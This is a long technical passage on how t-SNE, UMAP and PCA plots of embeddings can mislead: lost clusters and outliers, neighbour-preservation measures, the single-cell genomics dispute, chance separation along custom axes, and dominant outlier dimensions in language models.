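They ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default, so unfinished runs probably don't explain the missing clusters. On the three smallest datasets they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150, lighter-tailed curves for measuring similarity in the layout, and two other optimisation programs. None of these revealed the major clusters, even though one of the programs found layouts with better t-SNE scores on all three datasets. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, but its layouts had worse t-SNE scores. The problem is therefore the score t-SNE minimises rather than poor optimisation.

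That argument is convincing for the three smaller datasets but weaker for the Higgs data, because few people have studied its clusters and there is less agreement about what a correct picture would show. Yang and colleagues also did not report trying an exaggeration factor throughout the run, as Kobak and others recommend for large datasets.

People can find clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots when the data suit these methods. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 60 participants to draw a line around each cluster they saw in grey scatterplots, and compared the selections with the true classes. UMAP and t-SNE did best of twelve methods. Their precision, the share of selected points that belonged to the class best matching the selection, was 89 per cent for UMAP and 85 per cent for t-SNE. But the eight datasets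 had only 151 to 1,083 points, and Xia and colleagues had chosen them because at least one method separated their classes visibly. Another group of participants had picked the best perplexity for each dataset using the number and size of the classes, which nobody knows when the data are unfamiliar.

The two studies are compatible. If the classes in a small dataset are compact and the perplexity suits them, t-SNE will probably show them. But a plot of 100,000 embeddings with no separate clusters is weak evidence that the embeddings have no groups.

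### How far out a point can be

t-SNE plots are poor for finding outliers, which are points far from all the others. Even an isolated point's affinities in the original data add up to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points. If the point were very far from the rest in the plot, its affinities there would be much too small, and the attraction would pull it back.

The additive invariance makes this worse. A very distant outlier's squared distances to all other points share a large common term, which cancels. The outlier's probabilities then depend only on which points are slightly closer to it than others, so moving it ten times further away leaves those probabilities almost unchanged.

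Bergam and colleagues measure how far out a point is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. They prove that this number is at most about 3.27 in any stationary t-SNE layout of a large dataset, whatever the data. An outlier could still be easy to see under that bound, since the gap could be three times the diameter of the other points. Their results in practice are more worrying, because the number rarely exceeded 0.2 and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

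Bergam and colleagues ran one of their tests on ordinary data, a collection of 284,807 financial transactions. Of these, 492 are fraudulent, and many of the frauds are outliers by standard statistical measures. The test used a sample of 5,050 transactions with 50 frauds, a larger share than in the full collection. Each fraud in the sample had a positive outlier number relative to the regular transactions. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. This is one dataset and one kind of outlier, but the explanation in terms of affinities applies to any data.

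PCA shows outliers, but they can dominate the view because they account for so much of the variance. This happened when Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, whereas t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the clusters. On the BBC embeddings, adding about 1,100 distant points did not degrade t-SNE's picture of the five topics, whereas 220 points in the middle had halved its silhouette score. A viewer who cares only about the main groups might therefore prefer t-SNE. UMAP also hides outliers, but it tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

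### Two meanings of finding an outlier

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticises many common uses of t-SNE and UMAP but considers them suitable for identifying outliers. It cites Xia and colleagues as having shown that the two methods are the most effective for this task, ahead of PCA.

Xia and colleagues measured something else, which they call membership identification. In each trial, one point in the scatterplot was red, and the participant drew a line around the cluster that contained it. The researchers chose a difficult point, the one with the lowest silhouette score in the full space, which usually lies near the boundary between clusters. They compared the selected cluster with the point's true class, and precision was 86 per cent for UMAP and 85 per cent for t-SNE. The task did not require participants to find outliers.

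The confusion comes from Jeon and colleagues' broad definition of identifying outliers, which includes deciding whether a point is a member of a cluster or an outlier, typically to check whether the class labels are reliable. Under this definition, a word that lies between two topics may be an outlier, and t-SNE can help to judge which topic it belongs with. Bergam and colleagues use the term for points such as a word whose vector is unlike all others, which t-SNE will still place next to some cluster. Their result is therefore consistent with the user study.

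It is unclear how many people use projections for either task. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers seldom counted outliers or examined which cluster a point belonged to. In several works on business, where the datasets were small, researchers looked at each outlier individually.

One way to find unusual embeddings without a layout is to rank points by their distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour in the full space, with the largest distances first, so that isolated points appear at the top. This search would miss a tight group of more than ten unusual points, so it is worth repeating with a larger number of neighbours.

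## Neighbours on the screen and in the full space

t-SNE and UMAP often get cluster sizes, the gaps between clusters and the positions of outliers wrong, but neither method tries very hard to preserve these. Both do try to keep each point close to its neighbours, so neighbours are the fairest test of the two methods. On real data they usually lose more than half of the nearest neighbours, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

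### Two kinds of error

A reader can compare a picture with its data by choosing a number k and listing each point's k nearest neighbours twice, once in the full space and once on the screen. A false neighbour appears only in the screen list, and a missing neighbour appears only in the full-space list. Both lists have k entries, so every point has as many false neighbours as missing ones. Neighbour recall is the share of full-space neighbours that also appear in the screen lists.

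Five points, A to E, lie around a ring, and the gap between E and A is slightly wider than the other four. A picture cuts the ring at that gap and shows the points in order along a straight line, evenly spaced. With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour lists are as follows.

| Point | Nearest two in the full space | Nearest two on the screen | Missing neighbour | False neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | B, C | E | C |
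| B | A, C | A, C | none | none |
| C | B, D | B, D | none | none |
| D | C, E | C, E | none | none |
| E | D, A | D, C | A | C |

Eight of the ten true neighbours are still neighbours on the screen, so recall is 80 per cent. Recall counts all errors equally, although some are worse than others. On the ring, C is the third-nearest point to A, so it narrowly misses being a true neighbour. E is a true neighbour of A, but on the screen it is the point furthest from A.

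Two other measures take the size of the errors into account. Trustworthiness does so for false neighbours:

1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of points, and the sum runs over every false neighbour j of every point i. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the nearest point to i in the full space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, but with ranks measured on the screen. The fraction in front of the sum makes the worst possible score 0, provided k is less than half of n.

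In the example, that fraction is 1/15. The two false neighbours have rank 3, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. The two missing neighbours have rank 4, so continuity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. If the line were the data and the ring the picture, recall would still be 80 per cent, but trustworthiness and continuity would swap values. Low continuity therefore suggests that the picture separates neighbours, and low trustworthiness suggests that it puts unrelated points together.

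These scores are easy to misread without a baseline. In a random layout of 10,000 points with k = 10, recall is about 0.1 per cent, while trustworthiness is about 0.5. With the same number of points and the same k, a layout can have a trustworthiness of 0.99 and a recall of zero if the points it shows as neighbours are, on average, the 110th nearest in the full space.

### Why some neighbours must be lost

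A plane can hold at most three points that are all the same distance apart, so a flat picture cannot preserve every distance in a higher-dimensional space. Preserving neighbours is easier, because the distances can change as long as the same points stay closest. But a plane soon has too little room to preserve every point's neighbours as well.

In a plane, a point O can be the nearest neighbour of at most five other points. If O is the nearest neighbour of both P and Q, then PQ is the longest side of the triangle OPQ, so the angle at O is more than 60 degrees, and six such angles would add up to more than 360 degrees. In 300 dimensions, a point at the origin can have 600 others at distance 1 from it, one in each direction along every axis. The origin is the nearest neighbour of all 600, because any two of them are at least 1.41 apart. In any flat picture of these points, at least 595 of the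 600 will have another dot at least as close to them as the origin's dot.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions a picture needs to show correctly whether each pair of points are neighbours. They treat the data as a graph in which neighbouring points are linked. A picture preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all linked pairs are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least αr apart. If α is 1, a viewer can recover the whole graph by linking all dots that are less than r apart. A smaller α is more lenient because it allows some unlinked pairs to be closer together than some linked ones.

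For any fixed α, nearly all possible graphs need a number of dimensions that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, even if the picture uses an unusual kind of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance and α = 1, most graphs with n points need at least about n/15 dimensions, or about 667 for 10,000 points.

But most possible graphs look nothing like neighbour lists. In a graph picked at random, each of the 10,000 points would have about 5,000 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Nearly all of these still need more dimensions as points are added, but the number grows slowly. For 10,000 points with 30 neighbours each and α = 1, their formula gives a minimum below two dimensions, so on its own it does not rule out a two-dimensional picture.

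The argument about angles does rule it out. In a typical graph of this kind, hardly any of a point's 30 neighbours are neighbours of one another. A plane has room around a point for only five neighbours that are not also neighbours of one another.

Clear clusters do not generally solve the problem either. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which links are more common within clusters than between them, and found that the required dimension still typically grew with the number of points. The dimension depends only on the number of clusters if every point is linked to every other point in its cluster, but this exception does not hold when α is above 1.

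These results all concern typical graphs, which real embeddings need not produce. In real data, two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other, which makes the graph easier to draw. Rings and chains, for example, fit into a few dimensions however many points they have. The definition is also strict, since a single misplaced pair makes a picture fail. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a flat picture could preserve and how well real datasets would do.

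### Crowded screens and collapsing spheres

Distant points can also end up close together because the screen is crowded. Li and Mossel prove this for every method by a counting argument. A 50 × 50 grid over a square picture of 10,000 dots has 2,500 boxes, so at most 2,500 dots can have a box to themselves. At least 7,500 dots must therefore share a box with another dot, and the two are within 3 per cent of the picture's width of each other.

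Suppose the 10,000 vectors are scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1 in 300 dimensions. A typical pair is 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair is about 1.2 apart. At least three quarters of the dots still have a close companion on the screen, although no vector has one in the full space, so two dots can be close together without their vectors being similar. The companion may still be on the vector's list of nearest neighbours, since some vector has to be the nearest even when all of them are far away.

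For such a sphere, Li and Mossel also proved that t-SNE's best layout puts nearly all the dots in one tiny region. Zooming in on that region does not help, because the counting argument applies there too. Relative to the size of the magnified picture, most dots are still very close to a dot whose vector is far from theirs.

Actual t-SNE runs do not look this bad. Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from spheres of various dimensions, with a perplexity of 30.

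| Dimensions of the space | What t-SNE showed |
|---|---|
| 2 | A curve with most neighbours in place, but with a break in the ring |
| 3 | Recognisable neighbourhoods |
| 5 | Many distant points mixed together, with some neighbourhoods left |
| 20 | Worse mixing; the dots contracted during early exaggeration and then spread out again |
| 100,000 | A stronger contraction, and a smaller final picture than with 20 dimensions |

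The perplexity setting explains part of the difference between theory and practice. The theorem assumes one fixed width for every Gaussian, which leaves the affinities nearly equal. With a perplexity of 30, the program has to narrow the Gaussians, which magnifies small differences in distance.

To investigate the rest, Li and Mossel removed a band around the sphere's equator, which left two separate caps. Their theorem still predicts a collapse when the number of dimensions is large enough, but by Arora and colleagues' result about early exaggeration, t-SNE should separate the caps. Li and Mossel suggest three ways in which both could be true:

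- t-SNE puts all the dots very close together, but a viewer who zooms in sees the caps as two clusters, with the neighbourhoods inside each cluster lost.
- The caps are separate at the end of early exaggeration, and the later steps spoil the picture.
- The run settles into a layout that shows the caps well, although a collapsed layout would score better.

Li and Mossel tested this with 1,000 points in 20 dimensions. t-SNE drew the caps as two distinct clusters, but when they coloured the dots by a different coordinate, the colours inside each cluster were thoroughly mixed. This mainly supports the idea that t-SNE preserves the groups but loses the neighbours within them. It does not exclude the other two ideas, and 20 dimensions may be too few to show what happens in the limit. If t-SNE does settle into a good layout with a worse score, then it works partly because it fails to find the layout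 with the best score.

### How many neighbours survive in real data

Real data show the same pattern. On the MNIST digits, t-SNE separated the classes well but kept only about a third of the nearest neighbours.

In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on four datasets. They measured what share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its nearest neighbours on the screen, and how closely distances on the screen correlated with distances in the full space. t-SNE preserved the most neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to match all the distances between points, had the highest distance correlations.

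For one of the datasets, a language model had turned 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. UMAP and t-SNE both showed groups of paragraphs on topics such as mathematics and video games. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. PCA and especially MDS gave blurred pictures with little useful structure, despite good scores for preserving distances. The first two principal components accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variance, and most of the distances were so similar that MDS had little to reproduce in two dimensions.

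The neat colours in the Wikipedia pictures are weaker evidence of preserved neighbours than they seem. De Bodt and colleagues chose the colours by clustering the two-dimensional UMAP layout, then asked a language model to name the clusters. They say the clusters serve only to label the picture. A UMAP view coloured this way will look tidy whether or not it preserves neighbours in the full space.

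When applied to genetic data from 3,450 people, t-SNE and UMAP group people by recent ancestry, but a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. The plot then doesn't show the child's similarity to the other parent's group. Similarly, a word that belongs equally to two topics could appear close to one and far from the other.

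It is hard to say whether keeping a third of the neighbours is good. De Bodt and colleagues point out that nobody usually knows the best score a picture of a given dataset could reach. A third could be near the limit for two dimensions or well below it, so recall is more useful for comparing pictures of the same data than for judging a single picture.

### The dispute over single-cell data

The sharpest disagreement about these losses is in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and routinely publish t-SNE and UMAP plots of the results. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that these plots distort the data so badly that they hinder exploration.

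They used the Jaccard distance to compare each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on the screen. This distance is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct cells across both lists. The average was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 that share 14 cells have a distance of about 0.7, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours in the full space were also among the 30 nearest on the screen.

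Part of this loss happens before the step to two dimensions. Most researchers first reduce the gene data by PCA to a few dozen dimensions, and Chari and Pachter found that this step alone lost many neighbours. But when they compared the pictures with the PCA data, the average Jaccard distance was still above 0.8, so the step from PCA to two dimensions kept, on average, fewer than 10 of the 30 neighbours.

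Distances were preserved no better than neighbours. Chari and Pachter selected small groups of cells in which every pair was about equally far apart in the full space. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. Within such groups, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose between 4-fold and 200-fold.

They also overstate the theory when they write that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches a standard formula, 8 ln n / ε² with ε = 0.2, for how many dimensions are enough for any dataset of n points, but a particular dataset may need far fewer.

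Their most practical example compares cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. For each cell, they computed the share of its neighbours that came from the same kind of embryo. In one version of the combined data, the two kinds were well mixed in the full space but looked more separate in the picture. After a different scaling step, some populations were completely unmixed in the full space but looked well mixed in the picture. Someone who uses such a picture to judge whether a network represents English and French sentences in the same region could make either mistake.

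For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any shape they chose, including an elephant, while roughly preserving distances. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary pictures are just as arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, and two-dimensional PCA scored best on them. Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbours and classes and applied them to the same three datasets, with k = 10.

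| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | Above 15 per cent, but below 40 | Below 5 per cent |
| Neighbour accuracy (how often a cell's neighbours on the screen are of the same type) | Above 90 per cent | Below 62 per cent |

t-SNE and UMAP also scored more than 0.3 higher on the silhouette score, which means that the cell types were much more distinct on the screen. These results defeat the elephant argument in its strong form, because the elephant and the ordinary pictures are similar only by measures of distance.

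The two sides largely agree about recall. A recall below 40 per cent is in line with Chari and Pachter's Jaccard distances, although the datasets and values of k differ. They disagree about whether losing neighbours matters when most of the replacements are cells of the same type. Lause and colleagues think it often does not, because biologists are usually interested in cell types.

A layout can have high accuracy but low recall. Suppose each cell type has 1,000 cells, and a layout puts each type on its own island but shuffles the cells within each island at random. Its accuracy is close to 100 per cent, but its recall with k = 10 is about 1 per cent. An engineer who wants to see which topics a network separates can therefore rely more on accuracy. Finding the song most similar to another requires recall, and the Embedding Projector's neighbour list is better for that than the picture.

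Lause and colleagues suggest that preserving the original distances may even be undesirable. In their tests, neighbours on the screen were of the same type about as often as neighbours in the full gene space, or more often. They take this as a sign that distances based on so many noisy gene measurements are not very informative. Chari and Pachter had found the opposite. When they predicted a cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours, the predictions were consistently worse with two-dimensional pictures than with representations that had more dimensions. The studies used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours, so neither result refutes the other.

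The labels are another weak point, because researchers had assigned the cell types in most of these datasets with the help of clustering programs. Chari and Pachter note that common software passes the same neighbour graph to the clustering program and to the layout, so the two are likely to agree even if the graph is misleading. To address the problem, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This shows that the two methods can reveal distinct types when they exist, but since the simulated types were distinct from the start, it does not show how often the methods make gradual variation look like distinct types.

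Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, not to the embryo example. They accept that pictures distort distances and should not be used for further calculations, and they want researchers to check any finding in the full space. They still recommend t-SNE and UMAP for forming hypotheses. Chari and Pachter object that a viewer must already know the data to tell real patterns from distortions, which defeats the purpose of exploring.

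Measuring neighbours cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on what people do with the pictures. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor Leland McInnes, describe discoveries that began with a picture, such as unexpected clusters of retracted papers in a map of research abstracts. But successes that researchers pick from their own work do not show how often a picture has led someone to pursue a pattern that was not in the data.

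## Directions and principal components

PCA and the Embedding Projector's custom axes are linear, so they keep distances along an axis to scale and avoid many of the faults of t-SNE and UMAP. Their weakness is the choice of axis. A custom axis depends on the points the user picks, and PCA always takes the directions with the most variance. Either can produce a gap or a curve that means nothing, and PCA can also omit a distinction the network relies on.

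### The gap between two random groups

A custom axis can separate two groups of words that differ only by chance. Suppose someone draws 20 words at random from a vocabulary, splits them into two lists of ten, and plots them along the custom axis between the lists' centroids. If the embeddings have 200 dimensions that vary equally and independently, the two lists will still appear as compact groups far apart.

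The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Let every coordinate have a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, and let each list contain n words. In any one coordinate, the mean of a list has a variance of 1/n, and the difference between two such means has a variance of 2/n. Adding up the squared differences over d coordinates gives about 2d/n, so the centroids are about √(2d/n) apart. The custom axis runs along the line between them and therefore shows the whole distance. Along this axis, the words of each list have a standard deviation of about 1, as they would along any other. The gap is therefore about

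√(2d/n) standard deviations

With d = 200 and n = 10, the two means are 6.3 standard deviations apart along the axis, so the groups have practically no overlap. In a single coordinate, the means typically differ by only 0.45 standard deviations, but the axis combines the accidental differences from all 200 coordinates.

Separation that is due to chance disappears when the axis is tested on held-out words, which played no part in choosing it. These words do not share the chance features of either list, so when the categories do not differ, they fall on average halfway between the two groups, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true distance between the categories is δ standard deviations, the words that define the axis appear √(δ² + 2d/n) apart, while held-out words from the two categories appear δ²/√(δ² + 2d/n) apart. The table gives both distances for d = 200 and n = 10.

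| True difference | Gap between the words that define the axis | Gap between held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 8.5 |

A viewer who sees only the words that define the axis can hardly distinguish a true difference of 3 from no difference. The gap between held-out words is smaller than the true difference because the axis still points partly in a random direction, but it averages zero when there is no true difference.

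To run this test in the Projector, a user can add a mark to the labels of half the words in each category, define the axis by searching for only the marked words, and see where the unmarked ones fall. An axis between two single words does not need this step because every other word is already held out. This effect therefore does not explain the order of the words near "politics" on the axis between "worst" and "best", although a reader may still notice only the words that fit.

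The gap produced by chance also shrinks as the groups grow. In 200 dimensions, chance alone separates two groups of 100 by 2 standard deviations, but two groups of 1,000 by only 0.6. Smilkov and colleagues found a "surprisingly regular relationship" between email phrases ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks. They report no held-out test, but if each search matched thousands of the 35,000 phrases, chance would have added very little to the separation. They also suggest that a computer might one day generate and test ideas about directions by itself. A program that tried thousands of pairs of searches would find some that separated even the held-out words by chance, so it would need to confirm its best results on a further set of words.

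Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and this makes the effect weaker. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the same calculation gives the same formula with d replaced by an effective number of dimensions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The difference between two random centroids lies mostly along the widest directions, where the points within each group are also widely spread, so the gap is smaller relative to the spread. For the four-point PCA example at the start, with variances of 9, 4 and 1, the effective number of components is 14²/98 = 2 instead of 3. If an embedding has 200 components and the k-th has 1/k of the variance of the first, the effective number is about 21, and the gap between two random groups of ten falls from 6.3 to 2.1, which is still enough to mislead someone who expects two groups.

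### Features that PCA ranks low

PCA orders directions by variance, but the first components are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether variance tracks importance in networks trained on tasks they had designed.

One small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on held-out data. The two features also had the same role, since each determined one of the network's two outputs.

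Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last layer before the answers. They used linear regression to predict the activity of every unit from the value of a feature, and measured how much of the variance this explained on new data. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent.

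In a plot of the first two principal components, the dots formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature made no clear difference. A viewer would probably conclude that the network does one simple thing. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four.

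Training networks on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later principal components. The Projector computes only the first ten components, so such a feature could be missing from every PCA view it offers. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was a single easy feature. When there were enough easy features, they formed very clear clusters in t-SNE too, and the hard feature was again difficult to find.

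A custom axis should recover the hard feature if the user knows what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical vectors with and without a feature, which is how the Projector builds a custom axis. They then added multiples of this difference to the network's vectors. This flipped the network's output for that feature on every input, and it didn't affect the output for the other feature unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature, which has less variance, needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two groups of vectors lie closer together.

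### Why the variance is so uneven

One reason is that the network learned the easy feature first, almost at once. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that not both are, or it can check separately for each input being on alone. These methods affect the vectors differently, and a regression on the final answer misses some of the effects. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran another regression on every possible combination of the relevant inputs. The gap disappeared when they used this measure and trained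 the hard feature first.

A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. A feature present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. Part of this difference is arithmetic. If two groups of vectors are a fixed distance apart, the variance between them is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of points in one group. This product is 0.09 when p is 10 per cent and 0.25 when p is a half.

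PCA does not always hide the hard features. In some image networks, colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance, but in ResNets, a common design with shortcuts between layers, shape did, although it was the hardest. In other image tasks, the differences between features had almost vanished by the last layer. One combination of training settings gave the hard feature a slight advantage. All these networks were fairly small and their tasks artificial, although Lampinen and colleagues cite broadly compatible results from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The experiments show that the variance a feature explains may not match its importance, but they give no rule for working out one from the other.

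Variance still matters, however. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's vectors, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features predicted the labels reliably, the classifiers strongly preferred the easy one. A feature with high variance is therefore more likely to influence whatever someone later builds on the embeddings.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. A common method checks whether pairs of items that are far apart in one network's representations are also far apart in another's. By this measure, two networks that each computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Similarly, two projections may look alike because both show the same easy feature.

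In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features with the strongest signals because those are the easiest to find. They doubt that a better measure would solve this. Cosine similarity gave similar results, and ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as everything else. In the example network, the two answers can depend on at most two directions in the last layer, so variation outside those directions doesn't affect the output.

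Interventions are stronger evidence, but they test only features that someone has already proposed, usually using PCA, regression or clustering. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide another's contribution. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of what the network does. In their example, anyone who knew that the network gave two answers would see that the first two components could explain only one of them. Nobody has a full account of what a large language model does.

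### A few dimensions that dominate language models

Language models compute a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that depends on its context. In many of these models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how these coordinates affect cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance). The dot product in cosine similarity has one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution is easy to separate.

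In the last layer of the model XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions has an average value of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension stayed at 180, it would add 32,400 to the squared length of every vector, and the other 767 together would add about 460. Any two tokens would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whatever the other dimensions contained.

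These dimensions also vary a great deal from token to token, so they affect the ranking of neighbours, which a constant value would leave to the other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the similarities of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then removed the dimensions that contributed most and recomputed the similarities. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining dimensions could explain. For the four models that use context, the figures are for the last layer.

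| Model | After removing one dimension | After removing three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe (one fixed vector per word) | 98.7% | 95.4% |

In newer models, a list of nearest neighbours by cosine distance may reflect one to five coordinates out of 768. Those coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which users rarely want to know about. The older Word2Vec and GloVe embeddings do not have this problem.

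Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the similarities had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Their remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting the mean from each dimension and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with people's ratings of how similar two words are, in every layer except the early ones of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed poor at representing meaning, did about as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it doesn't change the variances. The Projector's "Sphereize data" option does not standardise each dimension, so users should do that before loading the file.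 The drawback is that standardising makes the variances more equal, which usually raises the effective number of dimensions and with it the gap between random groups on a custom axis.

Later work has found such dimensions in newer and larger models, and removing them makes some of these models less accurate. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions. At most 38 dimensions per model had extreme values for most inputs. Setting these to zero cut the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in pythia-12b and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in qwen-14b. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 per cent in any model. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, however, removing the extreme dimensions also made hardly any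 difference.

In most of the models, the extreme dimensions push the prediction towards very common tokens such as "the", and the other dimensions outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. This is compatible with the 2021 results, since the two studies used different models and definitions. A dimension can therefore affect the output and still carry little information about meaning. Standardising is reasonable for comparing the meanings of words, but the dimensions it shrinks may still be useful to the model.

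In the middle layers, fewer tokens have large values. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), these values occur in fixed dimensions, at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that very large middle-layer values cause one or two principal components to account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the values reach about 8,000. Models without such large values, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components to account for the same share.

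In one of these layers, even a PCA view that keeps 90 per cent of the variance may show little more than which tokens are full stops or come first, so a high share of variance does not mean that the view contains what the viewer is interested in. Rerunning PCA without the first token and the punctuation is a quick way to check.

### Arches from straight paths

PCA can also produce a curved plot from data that never reverse direction. The smallest example is a staircase of four points in three dimensions, where each step changes a different coordinate from 0 to 1.

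| Point | Full space | Position in the PCA view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.85, 0.35) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.35, −0.35) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.35, −0.35) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.35) |

The two-axis PCA view keeps 88 per cent of the variance and shows a U. No coordinate reverses direction in the full space, but on the second axis the last point returns to the height of the first, as if a change had been undone. By Pythagoras' theorem, points one, two and three steps apart are 1, 1.41 and 1.73 apart. On a straight line they would be 1, 2 and 3 apart, so PCA needs a second axis to fit the shorter distances, and this produces the bend.

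Statisticians call this arch a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, traced it to data that have a single underlying order but whose distances distinguish only nearby items. They studied multidimensional scaling, but the classical version of that method is equivalent to PCA when the distances are Euclidean, as de Bodt and colleagues note. An example is a series of texts in which each one replaces a few words of the last. Neighbouring texts share most of their words, but texts far enough apart in the series share none, so the distances between them are all about the same. PCA therefore plots the texts as an arch, even though they have a single order from first to last.

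For a long staircase, the position of step t out of n along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first always gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve, and plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself.

### Random walks and training paths

A random walk in many dimensions is very nearly a staircase. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random steps is typically about 0.01, so each step is almost at right angles to all the others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that such a walk produces the same cosines. They also derived the share of the variance in component k:

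6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore has 61 per cent of the variance and the second 15 per cent, so a random walk through thousands of dimensions with no preferred direction looks as if it lay mostly in a plane. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. The result holds for almost any distribution of steps with an average of zero, as long as the number of dimensions in which they vary is much larger than the number of steps.

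Researchers use PCA to picture how a network changes during training. They save all its weights at regular intervals, treat each saved set as one point, and plot the path. Earlier work noted that two components account for most of the variance of such paths. That alone is weak evidence that a path is simple, because two components also account for most of the variance of a random walk.

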